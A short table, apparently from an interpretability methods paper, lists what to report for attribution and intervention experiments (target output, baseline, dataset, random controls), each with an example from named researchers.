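| Target | The output number, and whether it concerns the correct answer or the model's own | Shilov and colleagues use the log probability of the model's top prediction |
| Baseline | The comparison value for attribution and the replacement value for interventions | Yavuz compares zero, averages and values from other questions |
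| Dataset | The source, number and length of inputs, any added text, and which inputs were for selection or testing | Choi and colleagues put a 30-token chat header before each 65-token web excerpt |
| Controls | How the random units match the selected ones, and the number of draws | Yavuz matches the number of neurons in each layer and makes one draw per question |
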